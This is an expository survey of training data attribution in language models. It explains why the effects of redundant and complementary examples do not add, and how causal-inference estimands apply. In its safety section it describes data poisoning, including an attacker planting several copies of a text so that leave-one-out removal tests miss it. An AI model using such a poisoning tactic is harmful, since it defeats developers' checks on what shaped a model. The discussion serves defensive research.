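# Training data attribution when examples interfere with one another in large models

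## What an attribution claim says and why interacting examples make it hard

In training data attribution, researchers try to identify which training data caused a given behaviour of a model. A developer might claim that two hundred bad answers in a training set made a chatbot hostile, or that one web page taught it a private telephone number. Such a claim implies a comparison with a second model that went through the same training without the data in question. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) accordingly defines attribution as estimating how a model's output would change if someone removed a training example or changed its weight.

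Most methods score each example separately and add the scores to estimate the effect of a group. The sum is right only if each example has the same effect regardless of what else is in the training set. Often the effect depends on the other examples, and then the scores can miss data that caused the behaviour or attribute the same behaviour to several documents at once.

### How documents come to depend on one another

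A large language model is a mathematical function that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. Developers start with random parameters and split the training set into batches. For each batch, they compute a loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text, and shift the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the text comes from web-scale collections. Developers often go through it only once, as Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) note in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*. Fine-tuning continues the process on a much smaller set chosen for a purpose. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 5,900 examples of bad advice about a single subject, such as careers.

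All these documents act on the same parameters, and each training step starts from the parameters the earlier steps produced. Once a model has learned a fact from one page, its loss on a second page with the same fact is low, so the second page changes the parameters very little. Other pages are useful only to a model that has already learned something else from earlier text, so their effect depends on whether that text was also in the training set.

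*LMD3* (2024) calls the belief that one can trace a behaviour to a specific set of examples the "data attribution hypothesis", with the implicit assumption that the set is small relative to the whole corpus. Nothing in the training procedure guarantees this. If ten thousand documents support a behaviour and any few hundred of them would be enough to produce it, no particular small set is responsible.

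### Behaviour scores, leave-one-out effects and group effects

Checking an attribution claim requires a numerical score for the behaviour and a definition of one piece of data. A training unit is whatever a developer includes or removes as a whole, such as a document, a cluster of near-duplicates or an entire source. Let N be the set of all units and S any subset of it. The behaviour score v(S) measures how much of the behaviour a model shows after training on S. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) uses this setup, where v(S) can be, for example, accuracy on a set of questions.

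Paulo and colleagues used a rate of misaligned answers. They collected ten answers to each of 44 questions, had another language model grade each answer from 0 to 9, and calculated the share graded below 3. Two training runs on the same data can give different scores because the starting parameters and the order of the data vary at random, so v(S) is best read as an average over runs. Paulo and colleagues trained twelve models for each filtered dataset.

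The leave-one-out effect of a unit a is the change in the score when one removes a from the full training set and retrains the model. Written so that a positive number means that a supported the behaviour, it is

v(N) − v(N∖{a}),

where N∖{a} is the full set without a. The group effect of a set G makes the same comparison for a whole set at once:

v(N) − v(N∖G).

*GUDA* (2026), a paper on image generators, examines how a model's behaviour would change if a group of examples had been absent during training. In each case, the rest of the training recipe stays fixed. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that changing any one of the measure of behaviour, the intervention or the training process can change how examples are ranked, even when every effect is computed exactly.

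Effects are additive when the group effect of every set equals the sum of its members' leave-one-out effects. Twenty-four units make about 16.8 million possible training sets, each with its own score, but under additivity all of these scores could be computed from 25 numbers, v(N) and one effect per unit. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) points out that, under additivity, one could also find the most influential group of a given size by sorting the units and taking those at the top, though a list made this way counts near-duplicates too often.

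The additivity in common attribution methods comes from the methods themselves. Influence functions use gradients and curvature, instead of retraining, to estimate the effect of removing training examples. Because they are first-order approximations, they estimate a group's effect as the sum of its members' effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* that the exact effect of removing a group and retraining need not be additive.

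### Two documents, three behaviours

Two documents are enough to show how additivity fails. Suppose a training set contains documents a and b, along with much other text that stays fixed, and let v be the rate at which the model correctly explains how to open a certain lock.

In one version, a and b are copies of the same instructions. The score is 0.8 if either is present and 0 if both are missing, so the pair is redundant. If a instead has the first half of the instructions and b the second half, the score is 0.8 with both and 0 otherwise, so the pair is complementary. If a and b are soup recipes and the model learned about the lock from other text, the score is 0.8 with or without them, so the pair is irrelevant.

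| Pair | v with neither | v with one | v with both | Leave-one-out effect of a | Leave-one-out effect of b | Sum of the two | Group effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Complementary | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Irrelevant | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The redundant pair has the same leave-one-out effects as the soup recipes. An investigator who removed documents one at a time would conclude that none of the four affects the score, yet deleting both copies of the instructions lowers it from 0.8 to 0. With ten copies, any nine can be removed without changing the score, so testing the removal of each pair and each triple would also show no effect.

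With the complementary pair, adding the individual effects overstates the total instead of understating it. Each document has an effect of 0.8, because removing either one ends the behaviour. The two effects sum to 1.6, which is twice the actual rate of the behaviour and above the maximum possible rate of 1.

The size of the discrepancy follows from a little algebra. Let x be 1 if a is in the training set and 0 if it is not, and let y do the same for b. Any score that depends on these two documents then has the form

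v = k + αx + βy + γxy,

which is the two-unit case of an expansion that Heidari and colleagues use for any number of units. The leave-one-out effect of a is α + γ, that of b is β + γ, and the group effect is α + β + γ. The sum of the leave-one-out effects therefore differs from the group effect by exactly γ, the interaction between the documents. For the redundant pair γ is −0.8, for the complementary pair it is +0.8, and for the irrelevant pair it is 0. A method that assigns each document one fixed contribution has no γ, so it cannot reproduce either of the first two rows of scores, however much data one gives it.

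Real training sets contain both patterns. Heidari and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to answer queries that chain three relations, such as adding 4, then 7, then 3. Groups of training data that taught the same relation were redundant, and groups that taught different relations were complementary. *ProxySPEX* (2025) analyzed a standard set of small images and found redundancy among very similar pictures and synergy, its term for complementarity, between pictures of different classes.

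Redundancy can also involve thousands of examples. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned a model on bad career advice, and its misaligned answers went from very rare to about 45% of the total. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed that rate, though it would have lowered it by about nine percentage points on average if each example contributed a fixed share. Training on a random 5% of the examples, roughly 300, produced about the same rate as training on the full set.

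### Potential outcomes and the no-interference assumption

Statisticians faced a related problem long before language models. In the potential-outcomes framework, a person in a medical trial has one outcome with the treatment and another without it, and the effect on that person is the difference. Nobody can observe both, so researchers compare the average outcomes of treated and untreated people.

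Two outcomes per person are enough only if other people's treatments make no difference. In *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis*, VanderWeele, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Halloran (2014) quote the statistician David Cox, who in 1958 defined "no interference" as the condition that the treatments of other units do not affect the observation on one unit. Donald Rubin made this part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA). Rubin's 1986 statement of the assumption, which *Regression and Causality* (2020) reproduces, also rules out hidden versions of a treatment, such as two strengths of a pill under one name.

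Vaccination violates the no-interference assumption because a vaccinated neighbour who does not catch a disease cannot pass it on, so one person's risk depends on who else has been vaccinated. VanderWeele and colleagues describe an illustrative cholera trial with figures from real data. In groups with 30% coverage, vaccinated people had 3.64 fewer cases per 1,000 a year than unvaccinated people in the same groups. With 50% coverage, the difference for the same vaccine was only 1.30.

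Halloran's *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (2024) describes a similar result from a real cholera trial in Matlab, Bangladesh, where the vaccine's direct effect shrank as coverage rose and no longer seemed significant at the higher coverage. This does not mean that these communities could do without the vaccine. Nor does it follow that both copies of the lock instructions are unnecessary, since each looks useless because the other is there.

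### Interaction is not the same as interference

Every person in the vaccine trial has an outcome, but the lock example has only one outcome, the model's score, and not one for each document. There, the training run receives the treatment, which is the whole list of documents. Separate runs do not affect each other, so Cox's condition holds. Attribution is still difficult because the documents' effects do not simply add together. This is called interaction, which means that the effect of one training unit on a behaviour depends on which other units are present.

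Interference arises when each document has its own outcome, such as how well the model can reproduce it. Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026) study an example in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*. A membership inference attack is an attempt to tell from a model whether a text was in its training set. They treat a text's inclusion in the training set as the treatment and the attack's score for that text as the outcome. If an evaluator trains a fresh model for each text, including one text does not affect another's score. To save money, evaluators often include many texts at random in one training run. Each text's score then depends on which others were included, because a single model has learned from all of them.

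Interference and interaction can each occur without the other. Suppose that a model recites document a with probability 0.5 if a is in the training set, plus 0.1 if b is. The outcome of a depends on the treatment of b, which is interference, but the two contributions add, so there is no interaction. The complementary pair has an interaction but only one outcome, so there is no interference. Both are common. Statisticians usually make interference manageable with an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces everyone else's treatment to a summary such as the share of vaccinated neighbours.

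SUTVA also requires that the treatment have only one version, which is a problem here because a text can appear early or late in training, and once or fifty times. Lesci and colleagues found that how strongly a model memorises a text depends considerably on its position in the training order and on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps.

Machine-learning papers use "interference" both for what statisticians call interference and for what they call interactions. In *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018), two examples interfere when learning one makes the model unlearn the other. This is close to the statisticians' meaning of interference because each example has its own measure of success. *MergeMix* (2026) uses "cross-domain interference" for the cross-terms that appear when one model trains on several kinds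 of data together. *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026) uses "interferer" for a data source that hurts accuracy on one target. These last two uses concern joint effects on a single result, so a statistician would look for interactions. Checking whether a paper measures one outcome per model or one per document helps show which problem it is about.

### What depends on these claims in safety work

Developers who filter training data to keep a model from learning something dangerous need to know the group effect of everything the filter removes. A filter that catches nine of ten redundant copies may achieve nothing. The few examples a filter misses can matter a good deal. In experiments in *Concept Influence* (2026), training on only the 10–20% of examples ranked most misaligned could produce a substantially more "evil" model than training on the full mixed dataset.

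Attribution can also be used to investigate a model that already misbehaves, such as one with emergent misalignment, a broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The cause may be poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents to change how a model behaves. An attacker can exploit interactions on purpose by planting several copies of a text, so that a test that removes one document at a time misses their effect because the other copies remain.

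Interactions between examples also complicate questions of responsibility, including copyright disputes and payments to data suppliers. If two suppliers contribute redundant documents, each can truthfully say that the model would have behaved the same without their contribution. If the documents are complementary, each supplier can be blamed for the whole behaviour, and leave-one-out effects don't show how to divide responsibility between them.

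## Stating the claim as a causal quantity

The claim that a document caused a behaviour can refer to several quantities. One investigator may mean that removing the document would eliminate the behaviour, and another that adding the document to most training sets would produce it. For one of two identical copies of the lock instructions, the effect of removing the copy is 0, while the effect of adding it can be as large as 0.8.

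An estimand is the exact quantity that a claim is about, and statisticians define it before choosing how to estimate it. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) describes separating the target from its approximation as a major lesson of recent attribution research.

### Removing data from the full training set

The leave-one-out effect, v(N) − v(N∖{a}), and the group effect, v(N) − v(N∖G), both measure what changes when data are removed from the actual training set. Leave-one-out effects are often close to zero in large datasets, even when some of the data clearly matter. In *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers on random subsets of a poisoned dataset and measured each model's confidence in the wrong label for one poisoned test picture. This confidence rose from near 0 to near 1 as the subsets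 grew from roughly 10% to 50% of the data. Models trained on all of the data were about as confident as those trained on half, so removing a single picture from the full set would have changed almost nothing.

### Adding a document to smaller training sets

Lin and colleagues therefore proposed measuring what a document adds to many smaller training sets and averaging the results. The average marginal effect of unit a at inclusion rate p is

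AME(a, p) = E[v(S ∪ {a}) − v(S)],

where S is a random set of the other units, each of which enters S independently with probability p, and E denotes the average over such sets. At p = 1, S contains every other unit, so this is the leave-one-out effect. At p = 0, it is the effect of adding a when all the other units under study are absent.

In the previous section's formula for two documents, v = k + αx + βy + γxy, adding a changes the score by α if b is absent and by α + γ if b is present. Since b is present with probability p, the average marginal effect of a is α + γp. For the redundant pair, α is 0.8 and γ is −0.8, so the average effect is 0.8(1 − p). For the complementary pair, α is 0 and γ is 0.8, so it is 0.8p.

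At an inclusion rate of 0.1, a copy of the instructions usually enters a training set without its twin and has an average effect of 0.72. At a rate of 0.9, the training set usually contains the twin already, and the effect is 0.08. The half-instructions show the reverse pattern. An average marginal effect is hard to interpret without its inclusion rate, since the same document's effect can differ ninefold between two rates.

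Comparing a document's average marginal effect at a low rate and a high one also gives some evidence about interactions. For two documents, the slope of the effect against p is exactly γ. With more documents, opposite interactions can cancel out, so a document that duplicates a second and completes a third can have the same average marginal effect at every rate.

### Banzhaf values, Shapley values and small changes in weight

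The Banzhaf value is the average marginal effect at p = 1/2. At that rate every subset of the other units is equally likely, so the value is a plain average over all of them. It comes from game theory, where it measures each player's contribution to a coalition. It is also a semivalue, which is an average of a unit's marginal contributions with weights that depend only on the size of the set the unit joins. *Data Banzhaf* (2022) proves that it tolerates more noise in the scores than any other semivalue before the ranking of two units can change.

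The Shapley value is also a semivalue. It averages over all inclusion rates from 0 to 1:

φ(a) = ∫₀¹ AME(a, p) dp.

Shapley's original formula gives equal weight to each size of S, from 0 to n − 1 other units, and splits that weight equally among the sets of that size. Lin and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree, because drawing p uniformly between 0 and 1 makes every size equally likely.

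Shapley values always add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between training on all the units and training on none, which makes them attractive for dividing a payment among data suppliers. This is because, for any rate p, the units' average marginal effects add up to the slope of the expected score as p rises. Averaging that slope from p = 0 to p = 1 gives the total rise in the score. Average marginal effects at a single rate generally don't add up to this total. At p = 0.9, for example, the effects of the two half-instructions sum to 1.44.

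Influence functions, which the previous section introduced, are based on a much smaller intervention. Suppose that document a has weight w in the training loss, where 1 is its normal weight and 0 means that a developer has removed it. The effect of infinitesimal reweighting is

dv/dw at w = 1,

the rate at which the score changes when a's weight changes very slightly. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, describe how attribution methods extrapolate from this rate to full removal. The extrapolation is exact if the score changes in proportion to the weight. It can fail badly if there is a threshold. If a model learns half of the lock instructions from any document with a weight above 0.3, a slight reduction from 1 has no effect, although removing the document ends the behaviour.

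The table gives the values for one document in each pair, except in the group-effect row. For the irrelevant pair, every entry would be 0.

| Quantity | Redundant pair | Complementary pair |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0 | 0.80 |
| Group effect of both documents | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Average marginal effect, p = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Average marginal effect, p = 0.5 (Banzhaf value) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
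| Average marginal effect, p = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.72 |
| Shapley value | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Infinitesimal reweighting, if the score is proportional to the weight between w = 0 and w = 1 | 0 | 0.80 |

Even the reweighting row describes an ideal calculation. According to *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Bae and colleagues showed that influence functions, as computed in practice, can track how a trained model responds when it has to stay close to its current state, rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. Investigators should therefore check an influence function's output against retrained models before reporting it as a leave-one-out effect.

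### Duplicates and complements can have the same Shapley value

A document can have a Shapley value of 0.4 whether deleting it would leave the score unchanged or end the behaviour. The Banzhaf value has the same problem, and so does any average of a document's effect over inclusion rates placed symmetrically around one half. Lin and colleagues used the rates 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 in most of their experiments, and these also give 0.4 for both documents.

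*Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if v(∅) is 0, there are 2ⁿ − n − 1 independent ways to change the scores of subsets of n units without changing any Shapley value. For two units, the only way is to change v({a}) and v({b}) by the same amount and leave v({a, b}) alone. Raising both by 0.8 turns the complementary pair into the redundant pair. For 24 units, there are about 16.8 million independent ways.

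This matters when people use Shapley values to choose data. A common method is to keep the examples with the highest values, but Tian and colleagues explain that this can select duplicates, because copies of a good example all have similarly high values. In some settings the selection is no better than a random one.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) proves that the units with the highest Shapley values form the best subset of every size if the score is an increasing function of a sum of fixed contributions, one per unit. Both lock pairs satisfy a version of this condition, since their scores depend only on how many of the two documents are present and never fall as that number rises. But removing one document lowers the score by either 0 or 0.8, not by its Shapley value of 0.4, so Shapley values can rank data correctly without predicting the effect of a deletion.

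Tian and colleagues propose splitting a model's accuracy into its correctness on each test example. For a single test example, they find that a threshold on the sum of Shapley values can indicate whether a model will be correct. In the lock example, one document (0.4) would meet that threshold for the redundant pair, but the complementary pair would need both (0.8). An investigator has to train models on some of the subsets to find out which case applies.

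Shapley and Banzhaf values also diverge as the number of copies grows. With ten copies of the lock instructions, each copy has a Shapley value of 0.08, and the ten values sum to the full 0.8. Each copy's Banzhaf value is only about 0.0016, because a random half of the data almost always contains at least one of the other nine. A ranking by Banzhaf value could therefore place all ten copies near the bottom, although together they cause the whole behaviour.

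### Effects on the recall of one document

All of these quantities concern a single score for the model. Claims about memorisation usually involve an outcome for each document, so they have to allow for interference.

In 2008 the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four effects for vaccine trials with the same structure. *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) writes them out for people who live in separate groups and can infect only members of their own group. In attribution, a training run corresponds to a group, because documents affect one another's recall within a run but not across runs.

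Let R(1; p) be the average recall of document i when i is in the training set and every other document is included with probability p. Let R(0; p) be its average recall when i is left out, and R(p) its average recall when i is also included with probability p. The formulas below compare p with a higher rate q, and they subtract in the opposite order from the vaccine formulas because a vaccine is meant to lower the outcome being measured.

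The last column assumes that document i has one near-duplicate and that the model recites i with probability 0.8 if either is in the training set and never otherwise. Then R(1; p) is 0.8 and R(0; p) is 0.8p.

| Effect | Formula | Meaning for recall of document i | Value for p = 0.1, q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | R(1; p) − R(0; p) | Including i, with the others at rate p | 0.72 at p, 0.40 at q |
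| Indirect | R(0; q) − R(0; p) | Including more of the others while i stays out | 0.32 |
| Total | R(1; q) − R(0; p) | Including i and more of the others | 0.72 |
| Overall | R(q) − R(p) | Raising the inclusion rate for all documents, i among them | 0.45 |

The total effect is the direct effect at the higher rate plus the indirect effect, here 0.40 + 0.32. When the inclusion rate rises from 0.1 to 0.5, average recall of the document rises from 0.15 to 0.60, but the document's direct effect falls from 0.72 to 0.40. An auditor who looks only at direct effects would conclude that memorisation had become less of a problem.

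Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, found this pattern in a real language model. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model on random subsets of 1,500 question-and-answer records, including each record with probability one half. A thousand of the records were unique. The other 500 were 100 sets of five, each with an original answer and four versions of it with one token (a word or part of a word) replaced.

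For each record, they measured how much including it in training lowered the model's loss on that record. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines memorisation as this quantity, which Hudgens and Halloran would call a direct effect at a fixed inclusion rate. The effect averaged 1.41 for unique records and 0.50 for those with near-duplicates. Yet the models' answers were closer to the true ones for records with near-duplicates, averaging 0.36 on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap that runs from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for unique records. Scores varied widely between records.

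The low direct effect is unsurprising at this inclusion rate, because for a record with four near-duplicates, at least one of the duplicates was in the training set about 94% of the time, whether or not the record itself was. Meeus and colleagues also found two near-identical pictures in a standard image dataset where the first influenced the model's prediction for the second as much as the second did itself.

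A single training run has one overall inclusion rate, so it can provide evidence about direct effects at that rate but not about indirect, total or overall effects, which compare two rates. Jia and colleagues make the corresponding point about vaccination, where estimating these effects requires at least two groups that do not mix.

The design of a memorisation test can also change its estimand. When an evaluator adds many test texts at random to a single run, Even and colleagues write the outcome for text i as Yᵢ(A₁, …, a, …, Aₙ), where a indicates whether text i is included and each A does the same for another test text. The direct effect then depends on how many other texts the evaluator is testing. In their simulations of linear regression, where interference was negligible, this design gave nearly the same results as training a fresh model for each text, but texts that duplicate one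 another could make the results differ.

### Average and expected effects

*Average versus expected causal effects under interference* (Karwa, Airoldi and Rubin, 2026) divides estimands into two classes. Average effects compare outcomes under two fixed conditions, such as training with or without document i when the training set has no near-duplicates of it. Expected effects average over random treatment assignments, such as including each of the other documents with probability one half.

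They write the outcome for unit i as

Yᵢ(z, e) = αᵢ + βᵢz + Bᵢ(e) + zCᵢ(e),

where z is 1 if unit i receives the treatment and 0 otherwise, and e summarises the treatments of the other units. Both B and C are 0 at e = 0. With e held at 0, the effect of treating unit i is βᵢ. The expected direct effect is βᵢ plus the average of Cᵢ(e) under the assignment rule, and both effects are then averaged over units. If C is always 0, the two are equal under every rule.

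In the recall example, let e be 1 if the near-duplicate is present and 0 if absent. Then β is 0.8 and C(1) is −0.8. Including document i has an effect of 0.8 without the near-duplicate and no effect with it. The expected effect at an inclusion rate of one half is 0.4, which is not the effect in any actual training set.

In this terminology, leave-one-out and group effects are average effects because they compare fixed training sets. Despite its name, the average marginal effect is an expected effect, as are the Shapley and Banzhaf values and the four effects of Hudgens and Halloran. Karwa and colleagues also show that, when units receive treatment independently, the slope of the average outcome against the treatment probability is the expected direct effect plus an expected indirect effect. The indirect effect is the sum of the effects that the other units' treatments have on unit i. In the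 recall example at p = 0.5, the direct and indirect effects are each 0.4, so the slope is 0.8.

Karwa and colleagues distinguish the assignment rule in an estimand from the one in an experiment. A researcher might run trials at several treatment rates to learn what would happen if 70% of people received a treatment. Similarly, an investigator may train models on random halves of a corpus to support a claim about the full corpus. Because the claim concerns an inclusion rate of 1 and the experiments use a rate of one half, the investigator needs a further argument to connect them.

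Expected effects often require much smaller samples to estimate. If ten near-duplicates are each included independently with probability one half, only one training set in 1,024 will lack all ten, on average. Karwa and colleagues prove that, under standard random designs, the sample size needed to estimate an average effect can grow exponentially with the number of interfering units. For an expected effect that matches the design, the required sample size can grow only polynomially. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to report expected effects, but a developer who plans to delete particular documents still needs to know the effect of deleting them.

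### Variation between training runs

Because training is random, Mlodozeniec and colleagues take the distribution of results over training runs as the target of attribution. They ask how that distribution would change if a developer removed an example and retrained.

One can measure the change by comparing the means of the two distributions, as the averaged score v(S) does, or their variances. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing another shifted the average only modestly but made the predictions vary far more from run to run.

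Removing training data can make dangerous models more likely without changing the average rate of misbehavior. Suppose that every model trained on a dataset misbehaves in 40% of its answers. After a developer removes some documents and retrains, half of the models misbehave in 80% of their answers and the other half never do. The mean is still 40%, but the chance of getting a model that misbehaves most of the time has risen from zero to one half. A claim about how often training produces a dangerous model should therefore use that frequency as its outcome.

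Random variation also makes a single retrained model weak evidence. Suppose that removing a document lowers the rate of misaligned answers by one percentage point on average, and that the rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of five points. If an investigator trains one model with the document and one without, and the variation follows a bell curve, the comparison gives the wrong direction for the effect about 44% of the time. Reducing the standard error of the difference to half a point would take about 200 runs of each kind, whereas a group effect of 40 points would be clear after a handful.

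Earlier researchers reported that influence functions could not predict the results of leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that much of this failure comes from noise, since removing one example from a large dataset changes the distribution of trained models so little that researchers need many runs to detect it. In their experiments with small networks, common attribution methods approximated the leave-one-out distribution well. This weakens one objection to the methods, but such a small effect is still of little use for investigating a behaviour with many redundant causes.

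### Removing, down-weighting, replacing and rewriting

An attribution claim also has to specify what would happen to the data. Besides no interference, the stable unit treatment value assumption requires what *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) calls consistency, meaning the outcome observed under a treatment matches the potential outcome in the claim. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* explains that a treatment may come in several versions as long as the differences between them do not meaningfully change its effect. When the treatment is a change to training data, differences between versions often do change the effect.

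Removing a document from the dataset also shortens training if the number of passes through the data stays the same. Removing a fifth of a fine-tuning set may therefore change the model through fewer training steps as well as through the missing examples. Training for the original number of steps avoids this, but the model then trains on the remaining examples more often.

Halving a document's weight can have a different effect from including it at full weight in half of the runs. If a model can learn the lock instructions from a single half-weight copy, every run with that copy scores 0.8. If half of the runs instead include the copy at full weight and the other half omit it, the first half score 0.8 and the second half score 0, for an average of 0.4.

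Replacing a document keeps the dataset the same size, but the result depends on the new text. In the complementary pair, replacing the first half of the instructions with a paraphrase would preserve the behaviour, while replacing it with a soup recipe would end it. Rewriting a document keeps its subject but changes what the model can learn about it, for example by turning bad career advice into good career advice. If misalignment then falls, the cause could be the loss of the bad advice or the presence of the good advice. Comparing the result with that of removing the document can help separate the two.

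Rewriting an example can change the score even when removing it does not. Deleting one of two identical copies leaves the lock score at 0.8, but changing a step in that copy so that it contradicts the other might lower the score, because the model would then learn from conflicting instructions. The new text would cause that drop, so the drop would not show that the original copy was necessary.

### A template for attribution claims

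A well-stated claim specifies six things. The table lists them for the example of two hundred bad answers that supposedly made a chatbot hostile. The details are invented.

| Element | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | What the developer changes as a whole | The 200 bad answers, as one group |
| Intervention | Removal, a new weight, replacement or rewriting | Removal without replacement |
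| Background data | Which other data are present, or at what inclusion rate | All of the other 9,800 fine-tuning examples |
| Training procedure | The starting model, the number of steps and any later stages, including whether the model generates some of its own training data | The same starting model and number of steps, with no later stages |
| Behaviour measure | The questions, the grading rule and the summary | The share of hostile replies to 500 fixed questions, according to one grading model |
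| Population of runs | Which random choices vary, and whether the claim concerns the mean or another feature of the distribution | The mean over random data orders |

With these details, the claim might become: "Removing the 200 bad answers together from the 10,000 fine-tuning examples, then training the same starting model for the same number of steps, lowers the share of hostile replies to these 500 questions from 30% to 5%, averaged over random data orders." This is a group effect of 25 percentage points, and another team with access to the data and the starting model could test it. A claim that one particular answer was responsible would have to be stated separately.

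## Choosing the training units and the exposure mapping

People who claim that two hundred bad answers made a chatbot hostile often also assume that another two hundred of the same kind would have had the same effect. Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable, because d training units can form 2^d possible training sets and an investigator can train models on only a few of them. Each result therefore has to stand for many untested sets.

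An exposure mapping makes the assumption explicit. Peter Aronow and Cyrus Samii gave a general definition in *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2013). Applied to a behaviour score, a mapping f assigns each training set S an exposure f(S), such as the number of bad answers in S. The mapping is correct if

v(S) = v(S′) whenever f(S) = f(S′),

which means that all training sets with the same exposure produce the same score.

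With 24 training units, a count mapping requires 25 scores, one for each possible count from 0 to 24. An additive model also requires 25 numbers, a baseline and a fixed contribution for each unit. The count mapping treats units as interchangeable but allows the tenth to have a much larger effect than the first, so it can describe a threshold, which a sum of fixed contributions cannot.

For claims about how well a model recalls one document, the exposure usually combines whether the training set includes that document with a summary of the rest. With k other documents, there are 2^(k+1) possible outcomes. Karwa and colleagues show that counting how many of the others are present reduces these to 2(k + 1), and recording only whether any are present reduces them to four. The simplest mapping ignores the other documents, which is the no-interference assumption. At the other extreme, every training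 set has its own exposure, and no run provides information about any other. Aronow and Samii leave the choice between these extremes to the researcher's judgment.

### What remains when the mapping is wrong

*Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (Sävje, 2021) separates two roles of an exposure mapping. The mapping defines the effect a researcher wants to study, and it usually also serves as an assumption that nothing else about the treatments matters. The first role does not require the second. For example, a vaccine researcher can compare people in vaccinated and unvaccinated households without assuming that infections never pass between households.

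If the assumption is false, a single exposure covers training sets with different scores. Sävje's solution is to average over them. For a behaviour score, the expected exposure effect of a compared with b is

τ(a, b) = E[v(S) | f(S) = a] − E[v(S) | f(S) = b],

where the averages are over the training sets that the experiment could have drawn.

Suppose there are two copies of the first half of the lock instructions and two copies of the second half, and the score is 0.8 if a training set has at least one copy of each half and 0 otherwise. Six training sets contain two of the four documents. Four of these have both halves and score 0.8, while the other two have the same half twice and score 0. Counting the documents is therefore a wrong exposure mapping, because it gives all six sets the same exposure even though their scores differ. If the experimenter draws the six sets with equal probability,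 their average score is about 0.53. Every set with one document scores 0, so the expected effect of going from one document to two is also about 0.53.

Sävje proves that a standard estimator, which weights each outcome by the inverse of the probability of its exposure, is unbiased for this quantity no matter how wrong the mapping is, as long as every exposure had some chance of occurring. But this quantity, like other expected effects, depends on the sampling rule. An experimenter who always took one document from each pair of copies would find an effect of 0.8 instead of 0.53.

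The precision of the estimate depends on how the errors are related. Sävje shows that large errors do little harm in a large sample if they are nearly unrelated across units. This condition is doubtful for documents in a single training run. For example, if the mapping leaves out the text from which the model learned a language, it will produce errors in the same direction for the recall of every document in that language. As with the inclusion rate, each run provides only one value of an exposure that describes the whole training set, however many documents the run contains.

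### Candidate exposures for training data

The table lists some exposures that an investigator might use, with examples of training sets that each one would put in the same class.

| Exposure | What it leaves out | Two training sets with the same exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Number of documents of a kind | Which documents they are, the amount of other data and the order | 250 documents among 1 million others, or the same 250 among 20 million |
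| Share of the corpus | The absolute number | 250 documents among 1 million others, or 5,000 among 20 million |
| Number of gradient steps that contain them | How many each step contains | 250 steps with one document each, or 250 steps with ten each |
| Position, as the number in each tenth of training | The order within each tenth, and the other data | 25 documents at the start of the last tenth, or 25 at its end |
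| At least one member of a duplicate cluster | The number of further copies | One copy, or fifty |

Even the simpler exposures require some decisions. A share can be measured in documents or in tokens, and a hundred long documents may contain as many tokens as a thousand short ones. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) describes experiments that set the share in tokens. A count can be the number of distinct documents or the number of times the model trains on them, and these numbers differ when training makes several passes through the data.

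An investigator can combine exposures, for instance by recording both the count and the position. The combined mapping assumes less, but it has more possible values, so each training run provides evidence about fewer other training sets.

### Choosing the unit

Grouping interacting examples into one larger training unit can remove the need to model their interaction. If an investigator puts both copies of the lock instructions into one unit, that unit has a leave-one-out effect of 0.8, and the exposure mapping no longer has to track copies. This is the effect of both copies together, so it doesn't assign responsibility to either one. The best unit is usually whatever the developer could realistically change. A developer deciding whether to license a news archive would use the whole archive as the unit, and one deciding whether to apply a filter would use everything the filter would remove.

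A unit can also be a whole training stage. *Accountability Attribution* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) defines the effect of a stage by comparing the final model with one trained the same way but without that stage's updates. The second model starts the next stage in the state it was in before the skipped one, and all other updates follow the usual procedure.

Zhang and colleagues estimate this effect without retraining. For each step in the stage, they approximate how later steps carry forward its change to the parameters, and calculate how that affects the final model's performance. They then add up these effects. In experiments on image classification and the detection of toxic text, the method identified stages that had introduced misleading correlations.

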